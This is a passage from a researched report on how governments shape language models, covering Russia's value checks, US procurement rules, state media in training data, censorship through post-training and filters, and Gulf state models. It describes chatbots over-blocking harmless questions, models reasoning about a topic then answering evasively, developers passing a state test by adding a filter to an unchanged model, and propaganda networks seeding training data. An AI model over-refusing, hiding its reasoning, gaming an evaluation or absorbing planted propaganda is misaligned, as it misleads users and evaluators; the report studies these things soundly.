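Two features of the draft could make the check easier to pass than it appears. First, the test tasks would be published and updated no more than once a year. Publication would improve transparency by showing outsiders what the state counts as a good answer, but developers could also train their models on the published tasks without changing how they answer similar questions. Second, examiners would test models through an API and see whatever the company chooses to serve, whereas Chinese assessors judge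 a model's direct output. A developer might therefore pass by adding a filter to an otherwise unchanged Qwen derivative, unless the final rules prevent it.

### Russia's reasons

Putin made the official case at a conference on 26 November 2026, days before the draft became public. According to Kommersant's *Putin Calls for Training AI Models on Domestic Values* (2026), he warned that models trained on foreign values would pass them on to millions of people, and called the issue one of sovereignty over "our thinking". He also asked scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training. Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, had made the case more mildly when Putin signed the law, speaking of giving Russian AI "its own color" to encourage its use in critical fields (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026).

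The analyst Anna Varfolomeeva sees a military idea behind this policy. In Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security Logic* (2026), she traces it to the mass protests in Moscow in 2011, after which the Kremlin began to treat Western values as a way to destabilise the state. Russia's 2014 military doctrine listed information activity that undermines "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions" as a threat. Varfolomeeva was writing in May about the March draft, which she read as a move to shut out ChatGPT and other foreign models. The adopted law fits that reading less well, since it leaves foreign models legal and encourages developers to build on Chinese ones. It also drops the rule about Russian datasets, which a state that mainly feared foreign values in training data would have kept. Russia's shortage of AI chips and computing power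 probably made that rule impractical.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale in the United States

The American requirement covers only language models that the federal government buys. President Donald Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that a model not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily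 find out about them.

The administration justified the order by citing cases in which it said developers had put a social agenda ahead of accuracy. In one, an image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. In another, a chatbot responded that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has an obligation not to buy inaccurate ones.

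The White House Office of Management and Budget turned the principles into purchasing rules in a memorandum of 11 December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. The rules rely mostly on paperwork. A vendor supplies its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and limitations, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Under the memorandum, agencies can ask for more, such as information about system prompts or the results of bias evaluations, but should avoid demanding trade secrets such as model weights. There is no national question bank or pass mark. Under the order, if an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays to remove the model.

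Critics replied that a government that defines neutrality is imposing its own values. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accused the administration of using its purchasing power to push companies to fit their models to its ideology. The order's wording supports the objection. The order gives DEI as its only example of a dogma and describes it as including concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which social scientists study and argue about. An accurate summary of the research on systemic racism would satisfy the truth-seeking principle, but an official who had read the order's preamble might still call it ideological.

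The administration can answer that every buyer sets specifications, and that an agency needs accurate answers from the software it pays for. The neutrality principle also lets developers encode ideological judgments if users can readily find out about them. A company could therefore arguably instruct its model to take a progressive or conservative line and still comply by publishing the system prompt. This exception makes the order weaker than its title suggests, but the order still makes neutrality a required value.

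### Who complies, who judges and what failure costs

Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, lists compliance with ethical standards and Vietnamese cultural values among its basic principles. This principle specifies little and has no examiner or score attached, so its effect depends on later regulations and on the separate rules that already require chatbots to follow the Communist Party line. The Chinese, Russian and American systems, by contrast, are specific enough to compare directly.

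| | China | Russia (draft procedure of November 2026) | United States (guidance of December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone offering generative AI to the mainland public | Developers seeking sovereign or national status | Vendors selling language models to federal agencies |
| Who judges | The provider or a hired assessor runs the tests, and the regulator handles the filing | One state research institute | The agency that buys the model |
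| Evidence | Data samples, keyword library, question banks and pass rates | Technical disclosures, API access and scored answers | Documentation, with further evaluations if the agency asks |
| Cost of failure | No public launch, or correction and suspension after launch | No status, so no state support and no reserved uses | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model |

The consequences of failing to comply probably affect developers' behaviour more than the wording of the values does. A Chinese company that can't complete its filing loses the whole domestic consumer market, so it has a strong reason to be more cautious than the standard requires. An American vendor that doesn't comply loses one customer, though a very large one, and it can offer that customer a separately configured version while selling its usual model to everyone else.

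Russia is in between, and its position could change quickly. As of August, officials planned to keep the check voluntary but make passing it the way to qualify for state support and public procurement, according to BFM.ru's *AI in Russia Can Be Checked for Spirituality and Morality* (2026). The authorities have yet to introduce specific penalties for violating the law, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). But each use that the government reserves from March 2027 onwards will make failing the check more consequential, and the government can add more uses without going back to parliament.

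The American rules are the easiest to reverse, because a later president can revoke an executive order by signing another. A new administration could also keep the procurement rules but replace DEI with a different example of dogma.

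## How state media and official text enter training data

The rules in China, Russia and the United States apply to companies that want something from a government, such as a contract or permission to launch. A government can also influence models whose developers want nothing from it, by publishing large amounts of its own text on the public web and removing what other people write there.

### How much official text is on the web

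Many training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases about 2 billion web pages a month. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) searched FineWeb, a cleaned version of the archive made for pretraining, and found 118 million articles from state media websites in 114 languages. It used the State Media Monitor database to separate outlets whose content a government controls, such as Russia's RT, from editorially independent ones, such as the BBC.

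In English, controlled and independent state media together make up only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of each crawl, but controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump, which began in late 2024, to publishers that opted out of web crawlers. Pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while pages from controlled outlets changed far less. These shares use the database's 2025 ratings, which moved the US government's foreign broadcasters into the controlled group. With the 2022 ratings, the share rose from 33 to 82 percent.

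State outlets supply a large share of the pages in some smaller languages, including 17.8 percent in Uyghur, 8.3 percent in Turkmen and 7.8 percent in Belarusian. A high share does not always indicate propaganda, since independent public broadcasters supply 7.7 percent of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. The Uyghur figure is hard to interpret because the controlled outlets, which account for just over half of it, may include the American-funded Radio Free Asia as well as Chinese outlets.

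For Chinese, the share is only 0.2 percent, because the Chinese web is so large. But this method counts only pages on the outlets' own sites, so it misses official text copied by other sites.

### Tracing Chinese state text into models

*State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026), is the most thorough attempt to follow copies of state media text into training data. The first five of its six studies concern China's state-coordinated media, meaning news text that the government has scripted or curated, whichever outlet prints it. The team had 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

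Study 1 looked for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set that also derives from Common Crawl. For each pair of documents, the researchers counted every sequence of five consecutive words and calculated

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a and b are the lists of counts for the two documents. The result is 0 if they share no sequence and 1 if their counts are proportional. The team treated 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample, and even among pairs that scored only 0.2 to 0.3, they judged 86 and 95 percent respectively to involve copying.

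About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents matched, or 1.64 percent. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent. The share for football and the weather was close to the overall rate. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer that blocked all those sites would still have collected most of the copied text.

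The paper also reports that matching documents were 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison is uneven because it sets text copied anywhere on the web against pages from a single site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12. Many matches are stock official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet, and few are reprints of whole articles.

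An open dataset can't show what OpenAI or Anthropic trained on, so Study 2 tested their models for memorised text. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and a similar number typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorised if the number of character edits needed to turn the continuation into the real ending, divided by the length of the longer of the two, was below 0.4.

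The models had memorised between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary phrases. This is good evidence that the state phrases were in the training data. It doesn't show how much state text the companies used or where they got it, and the percentages don't apply to state media in general because the team chose repetitive, distinctive phrases.

Study 3 tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The team took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 documents. One version received scripted news, another received unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third received ordinary Chinese web pages. All versions then had the same English training in answering questions. GPT-4o judged their answers to 144 questions about China against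 those of a model without the extra pretraining.

After the model was trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. The other two collections had a weaker effect in the same direction. The comparison with unscripted news suggests that the official wording matters, not just the choice of events. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

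This is the only one of the six studies that directly demonstrates a cause, but the conditions were artificial. A journal reviewer objected that commercial models learn from far more varied text, in which propaganda is a small fraction. The researchers replied that the fraction is large for sensitive political topics, as Study 1 found, but agreed that the experiment establishes only a plausible mechanism. They also acknowledged that text used late in training tends to have more influence. The effect appeared again in Llama 3.1. It weakened when the team translated the question-answering examples into Chinese, so post-training may undo part of what pretraining does.

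### The same question in two languages

The Llama experiment changed answers in Chinese more than answers in English. If commercial models were trained on the same kind of text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese. In Study 4, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell which language each came from, and asked nine research assistants to choose the more favourable one. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time for other questions. When language models were the judges, the figure for China ranged from 68.8 percent with Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2 percent with Claude 3 Opus.

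Study 5 repeated the test with questions that real people had written about Xi or the Communist Party, 822 from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The pattern was the same, so it is unlikely that the researchers' wording produced it. In a sample of the ChatGPT conversations, half of the political requests were for material for school essays or work tasks, so a slanted answer may reach people besides the user who asked.

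Neither comparison can isolate the state's role, because people who write in Chinese may praise China for their own reasons, and companies may put less post-training effort into Chinese than into English.

Study 6 therefore looked beyond China, at 37 countries where at least 70 percent of the main language's speakers live in the country itself, which makes it easier to connect the language with one government's media policy. The researchers asked GPT and Claude models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom scores. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured its leaders and institutions, compared with the English answers. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly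 more critical.

This result is a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also tend to have fewer independent websites for other reasons, such as poverty, and models may work less well in their languages. The team found that the pattern held under five other measures of media freedom, and mostly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language. It largely disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the country where the language is spoken, so these languages do not just produce more flattering answers about every government.

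The commercial models in the paper date from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers repeated Studies 2, 4 and 6 on the newest models available when it appeared. *Cross-National Audit*, the part of their website that covers Study 6, lists nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Lower press freedom still went with more favourable answers across the 37 countries and China, with a correlation of −0.89. All the newer models still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They also completed far more of the memorised phrases than the older models did. Larger models generally memorise more of everything, so this doesn't mean that developers are using more state text.

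The replication excluded any question that a model refused in either language, whereas the original study kept refusals. This affects comparisons between models because DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5 percent. DeepSeek's score therefore leaves out about a third of the test, probably including many of the most sensitive questions.

Together, the studies make it likely that state control of the media affects the answers of models the state doesn't regulate. The size of the effect in a commercial model is unknown, because measuring it would require retraining the model without the state's text.

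### What censorship removes

Researchers can search training data for scripted articles that a government has added, but deleted posts and posts that people were too afraid to write are missing from it. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) studies the effect of these gaps. It defines censorship bias as the result of training a model on the text that remains after state censorship, including self-censorship. Such a model may be less likely to express views that censors routinely prohibit, even if its developer has never tried to suppress them.

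To measure this, they built a classifier that distinguishes Chinese text that has been through censorship from text that has not, with 91 percent accuracy. They tested the most popular models with it and found evidence of censorship bias in every one. That accuracy is too low to judge a single answer but high enough to detect a tendency across many. The harder problem is that censored and uncensored Chinese writing may also differ in vocabulary and subject matter, and a classifier can pick up on those differences too.

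Missing text is harder for a developer to correct than added text. A developer can delete copies of a scripted article but can't restore a discussion that never took place. It would have to find other sources, such as Chinese writing from Taiwan or overseas, which comes from people with different experiences. Ahmed and colleagues are particularly concerned about Chinese speakers abroad, who could be affected by censorship through a chatbot even though the censors have no authority over them.

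### Official text supplied to developers

Propaganda departments wrote most of this material for human readers. Waight and colleagues write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence language models in the past. They expect governments to try in future, if they are not doing so already.

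Governments can also supply text to developers openly. China's Interim Measures, the 2023 rules for chatbots, promote public platforms for training data and wider access to high-quality public data. These platforms suit companies that must keep illegal content out of their data, because official text is unlikely to fail checks for it. Russia has similar plans for government data and for digitised material from cultural and scientific institutions. India and several European countries also pay for language collections, mainly to improve coverage of their languages.

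Official text can also become training data without a government programme. The Xuexi Qiangguo articles in Waight and colleagues' research came from MNBVC, a collection of Chinese text that anyone can download. A developer may choose such a collection for its clean, well-written Chinese and end up training its model on the political content too.

An official collection probably has more influence per article than the same text scattered across the web, because a developer who chose it is less likely to filter it out. The scripted-news version of Llama is the closest thing to a test of this, and a few thousand articles were enough to change its answers. Outsiders can't tell how many commercial models use such collections, because few companies publish their training data.

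### Websites built for crawlers

The clearest suspected case of deliberate seeding of training data is Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of about 150 websites. It copies material from Russian state media, officials and influencers, and it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". A month later, the company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

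A planted article can change what a model learns in training only if it gets into a web archive, passes the developer's filters and leaves a trace in the model. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, looked for evidence at each step. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a directory of its pages, which helps crawlers find them. 40,000 pages would be only 0.002 percent of a single monthly crawl, but they could be a much larger share of the pages on a narrow subject, such as a rumour about a Ukrainian official.

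DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned Pravda's text because it used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Tests with older propaganda gave mixed results. Given the opening of a 2023 RT article about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the model reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Common Crawl captured only some of the text from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network. The network's ordinary pages load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive saved empty pages. But its sites also carry paid press releases that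 don't depend on JavaScript, and the model reproduced one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost word for word.

DFRLab concludes that the Pravda material will "almost certainly" skew future models. Its own tests don't justify that much confidence, because one campaign's pages were in the archive but apparently not in the model.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) proposes data voids as a different explanation for NewsGuard's result. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim or calling it unverified. Almost all the citations came from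 questions about obscure details that mainstream media had not covered. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for wording some of them to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

Their figures are a useful correction to the claim that chatbots repeat Russian propaganda a third of the time, but they are weaker evidence against deliberate seeding. Only three of the 13 questions concerned widely debunked claims, so the comparison between widely covered and obscure subjects relies on very few examples. Unintended exposure and deliberate seeding are also compatible explanations, because a propagandist who wants to influence a chatbot would do best to write about subjects that nobody else covers. Lawfare has argued that both occur.

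Both NewsGuard and Alyukov's team tested chatbots that can search the web, so their results provide little evidence about training data. Search is a separate route, and a quicker one for a propagandist, but a company can close it by blocking a site. Li and colleagues tested this route with four older models and 251 disputed territories. When they supplied articles from a claimant's state media, the answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was largest with articles in English, which governments write mainly for foreigners. Russia has far more of these than Ukraine, with 215,984 against 4,066 in one sample from state-controlled outlets. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it.

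Removing planted text from training data requires more judgement than blocking a site from search. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data and believe they were the first to do so. They also filtered Russian text by topic, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses one side of subjects such as the war in Ukraine and gay rights. Filtering by topic keeps out one-sided material but leaves the model with less Russian writing on those subjects. It also requires developers to decide which topics a government has distorted too much to use.

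## How post-training and filters enforce political limits

Even filtered training data contains forbidden text, so a finished model can usually produce answers that its government would censor. Developers keep these answers from users with post-training and with filters and system prompts. Post-training changes the model's weights, so every copy of the model carries the changes. Filters and system prompts exist only in the provider's service, so they don't apply to downloaded copies.

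### One question through a chatbot

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed view of working services in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they put 80 questions, including "Who is the leader of China?", to five chatbots: Baidu's, DeepSeek's, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. They asked each question five times in English, in simplified Chinese and in traditional Chinese, and recorded what the screen showed and what the company's server sent.

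The service first runs its own input check, and a question that fails it never reaches the model. Kimi's check blocked the leader question in simplified characters but not in traditional ones, so it was probably matching words rather than analyzing meaning. Input checks were also consistent. Every service except Baidu's blocked the Chinese versions of a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 on all five runs. The keyword libraries that China's standard describes would produce this pattern.

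If the question passes, the service adds its system prompt, which can contain political instructions. All five services could also search the web before answering, and three sometimes stopped after the search results arrived.

The weights matter only at this stage, when the model generates text from the question, the system prompt and any search results. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps, which some services display, before its answer. Post-training can shape both. In one recorded case, Qwen's model produced a short, correct answer that named Xi Jinping.

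The service also runs an output check, which inspects the text as it appears on the screen. The server had already sent Qwen's complete answer when the check rejected it, and the page replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content. DeepSeek's output check blocked the same question in at least four of the five runs in each language. A company could avoid such visible deletions by checking the whole answer before sending any of it, but users would have to wait longer.

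Output checks were much less predictable than input checks. They intervened in at least one of five runs for 349 combinations of question, language and service, but in all five runs for only 29 of them. A model words its answer differently each time, so a forbidden phrase may appear in only some runs.

The team found identical blocking when it ran tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship. Filters of this kind also exist outside China. OpenAI appears to run users' prompts and its models' replies through a separate moderation system, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025).

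Comparing a downloaded model with the company's chatbot shows roughly how much censorship the service adds. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions about China that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 censored but three American models did not flag as harmful. R1's limits remain when someone runs the model privately, so they are in its weights. By contrast, the downloaded version of Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of these questions, while the official web version was far stricter.

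Earlier models varied in the same way. Yu tested several in early 2024 for *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*. DeepSeek's answers followed the Party line both on its own website and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Baichuan, another Chinese model, criticised political interference in China's courts on Hugging Face but called the courts independent on its official site. These comparisons assume that a company's website runs the same version of the model as the version it offers for download, which outsiders can't confirm.

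### Teaching the approved answer

A developer that wants its model to follow the Chinese government's position on Taiwan could write a training example that pairs the question "Why do some people in Taiwan support independence?" with the answer "Taiwan belongs to China, and attempts to divide the country will fail." Supervised training on this example makes the model more likely to give that answer to this question and similar ones. For preference training, the developer would add a second answer, "Many of them see themselves as Taiwanese and value their elected government," and mark the first as better. To teach the model to refuse, the developer would replace the approved answer with "I can't discuss this topic."

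Developers don't have to state a rule in either format. The model generalises from the examples, so the limit it learns depends on which ones the developers chose and can be wider than they intended.

Naseh and colleagues measured how few examples it takes to train a model to censor a topic. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and mixed in censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 censored answers in the training data, the model censored 95.5 percent of its answers to 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82 percent, or 98.5 percent when all ten used the same refusal sentence. The model's scores in mathematics and science barely fell, but the censorship spread to other sensitive subjects, and the model began to skip its reasoning on ordinary questions about biology, chemistry and physics. Alibaba had already post-trained the starting model,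 so a model from another developer might need more examples.

R1 mostly learned to give approved answers rather than refuse openly. Of its censored replies, 97.3 percent were stock statements favourable to China and only 2.7 percent were open refusals. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13 percent of the same questions. This suggests much of R1's censorship came from later training, although the comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers had kept only questions that R1 censored.

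Alibaba's models may be moving the same way. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked several generations of Qwen 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none, but their answers received the highest possible score for Communist Party framing. China's standard limits refusals, which gives developers a reason to make such a change. The evidence is thin, though, because the test was small and a single AI model scored the answers. That model also labelled two of the Qwen3.5 answers as similar to refusals.

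### DeepSeek's reasoning and its final answers

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used R1's visible reasoning to find the point at which sensitive content disappears. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. In February and March 2025 they asked R1, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's API, to comment on each one. They then calculated

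relevance = 100 × (topic words in the final answer) / (topic words in the reasoning)

DeepSeek produced neither reasoning nor an answer for twelve topics (1.9 percent). Its server rejected four with an error message and returned an empty reply to the other eight. For another 72 topics (11.1 percent), the reasoning used words from the topic but the answer used none of them. This happened most often with legal institutions, politics and history, and never with 20 comparison topics such as global warming and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

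In those 72 cases, the question had passed any input check and the model had already generated text about the topic, so the suppression came later. Post-training may have taught R1 to reason about a subject and then answer evasively, in which case the suppression is in the weights. Alternatively, a filter on DeepSeek's servers may have replaced the answer after the model wrote it. The audit used the company's API, so it can't show which of these happened. Repeating it on a downloaded copy would help, since any suppression that remained would have to come from the weights.

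Weights alone can produce such a gap. When Naseh and colleagues asked QwQ-32B to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square, its reasoning described the protests and the killings and noted that the subject was sensitive, but its final answer declined to give a summary. Downloaded R1 usually skips the reasoning on questions it censors and gives a stock answer instead. Those were direct questions in English, however, while the audit asked for comments in Chinese.

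Qiu and colleagues also tried to estimate what R1 would have answered without suppression. They gave its reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and compared V3's answer with R1's. Words such as "transparency" and "facts" were often missing from R1's answers, while "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, appeared more often. This part is less convincing because V3 has its own style and political training, and words like "innovation" are common in many kinds of writing.

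### Political limits inside the weights

Interpretability researchers study the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They look for a "direction", a pattern in these numbers that strengthens or weakens along with some behaviour. If artificially strengthening the pattern changes the output, the pattern probably helps cause the behaviour.

*Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) found a direction for refusal in eight open-weight models from American and Chinese companies. The direction was derived from harmful and harmless requests, so it concerns refusal in general, not only on political topics. The paper also tested three small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. These models refused 25 to 44 percent of prompts on subjects sensitive in China, compared with 7 to 26 percent of harmful requests. The models also skipped their reasoning on 60 to 75 percent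 of the sensitive prompts and on about 5 percent or less of the others.

The researchers call this skipping of reasoning "thought suppression" and found a separate direction for it. When they weakened that direction in one model, it reasoned normally and listed reasons why the Tiananmen killings are taboo in China. Post-training had left the information in place and changed only whether the model used it. The altered answers are not the model's true opinion, because they depend on how much the direction is weakened. As the researchers weakened it further, the model's answers about Taiwan changed from repeating the Chinese government's position to acknowledging that the issue is complex, and then to recognizing Taiwan as an independent country.

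R1 may skip its reasoning because of how DeepSeek trained it. According to Cyberey and Evans, the company evaluated R1's entire response for safety, including the reasoning, and empty reasoning can't contain anything forbidden. But skipping the reasoning doesn't seem to cause refusals. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 skipped its reasoning in 96 percent of its refusals, but when the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning, it refused only 3 of 100 requests.

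Studies disagree on the refusal rates. Naseh and colleagues tested the same three small models on their own questions and found that each censored 0.3 percent or less. The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference. They found that OpenAI's o3-mini also refused about 83 percent of a public collection of China-related prompts, apparently one that Cyberey and Evans used. Some of the refusals that look political may therefore be ordinary safety refusals.

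Frank distinguishes detecting a political subject from acting on it. A simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations for five sensitive topics could identify questions on a sixth with 94 to 100 percent accuracy. This worked in all eight models tested, including one from Microsoft. Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model, also detected political content but refused none of the English questions, so detection alone is not a sign of censorship.

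Frank also compared the political direction with the one for harmful requests, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In four of five models, the similarity never exceeded 0.07 in any layer, though Yi had a small negative value. Political limits in those four models therefore do not look like a by-product of general safety training.

Frank's claim that removing the political direction cleanly removes censorship has weaker support. Across three models combined, accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive answers fell from 6 to 4. In Qwen3-8B, the removal also reduced factual accuracy, and 39 percent of answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen.

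A companion paper, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), looks for the components that turn detection into refusal in Qwen3-8B and two American models. In each model, a small component in the middle of the network seems to start the process, and later components strengthen the signal. No single component controls refusal. In Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, disabling the first component left all 30 refusals in place, and disabling 26 components left 18.

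In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They trained software to describe both models with one dictionary of internal features, and reserved sections of it for features found in only one model. Qwen's section contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without any intervention, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda when they strengthened the feature and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. They also found a similar feature in a small DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

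Llama's part contained a feature for American exceptionalism. When the researchers strengthened it, the model asserted American superiority. The feature appeared in four of five training runs, while the Chinese feature appeared in all five. No American law required Meta to teach its model this view, so a political feature does not prove state instruction. The researchers do not say whether either feature came from deliberate training or from the data.

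### Why developers may block too much

A developer can make two kinds of mistake. It can let through a forbidden answer, or it can block a harmless one. Let p be the probability that an answer breaks the rules, C the cost to the company if it does, and c the cost of blocking a harmless answer. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

p · C > (1 − p) · c, or p > c / (C + c)

If a forbidden answer harms a company 99 times as much as a needless refusal, the company should block any answer with more than a 1 percent chance of breaking the rules. For a Chinese provider, a forbidden answer can lead to suspension of the service, while a needless refusal may only annoy a user. Ablove and colleagues mention two services that the authorities reportedly ordered to close in July 2023 for failing to meet legal requirements, although not over any particular answer.

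China's must-answer test discourages needless refusals only in the model's direct output, so a company could apparently pass it and then put a very cautious filter around the model. QwQ-32B fits this strategy because it has few limits in its weights and many on its website.

Blocking the leader question is good evidence that services restrict more than they must, since naming the head of state breaks no rule. The differences between companies also suggest this. Of the 240 questions, counting each language version separately, Baidu's service blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. All five operate under the same Chinese rules, so much of the difference must come from the companies' own choices. Baidu may not be the most restrictive overall, though, because these figures exclude evasive or approved answers from the model itself, which Doubao's model may give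 more often.

Some of this excess is probably accidental. A keyword filter can catch a leader's name in any sentence, and the Taiwan experiment showed that a few training examples can make a model censor subjects nobody selected. But blocking the name of the country's leader is an easy mistake to notice, and three of the five services still did it in March 2025, well over a year after Chinese chatbots opened to the public. The companies had little reason to fix it quickly, even if nobody intended it.

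## State ownership and cultural fine-tuning in the Gulf states

Chinese companies limit their chatbots' answers to satisfy a regulator. In the Gulf states, the government or a body close to it usually builds the model itself, and the developers' technical papers show some of the choices they made.

### Who owns the models

Two state institutions in Abu Dhabi build most of the Emirati models. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes Falcon, belongs to the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council. Its recent Arabic models are the Falcon-H1-Arabic series (2026). The government-founded Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes Jais with the American chip maker Cerebras and with Inception, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. *Jais 3* (2026) presents the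 current version, six open-weight models released in November 2026. The largest has 375 billion parameters.

MBZUAI and G42 also released K2 Think, a reasoning system, in September 2025. The first version had 32 billion parameters and was built on a Chinese base model. *K2-Think* (2025) explains the system's public release as a way to learn how to run such systems well, which is an engineering aim rather than a cultural one. MBZUAI has since pretrained its own model family, K2 Horizon, and Jais 3 is the Arabic adaptation of that family.

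Saudi Arabia's ALLaM is available to the public through Humain Chat, which launched in August 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the country's de facto ruler, chaired Humain when the company launched, and its chatbot answers questions about him. Humain now has a MiniMax-built model, which may soon replace ALLaM in the service.

Qatar's Fanar comes from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, and the country's communications ministry sponsored the first version, according to *Fanar* (2025). The second version appeared in March 2026. In *Fanar 2.0*, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) write that running the whole system themselves allows "alignment with national values". They also say the platform doesn't depend on outside AI providers, but its 27-billion-parameter language model is a further-trained version of Google's Gemma 3.

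According to *Jais 2* (2026), the Jais team built the previous version of its model "in the Arab world for the Arab world" and wanted it to reflect the social, moral and poetic nuances of Arabic.

### Laws that punish speech

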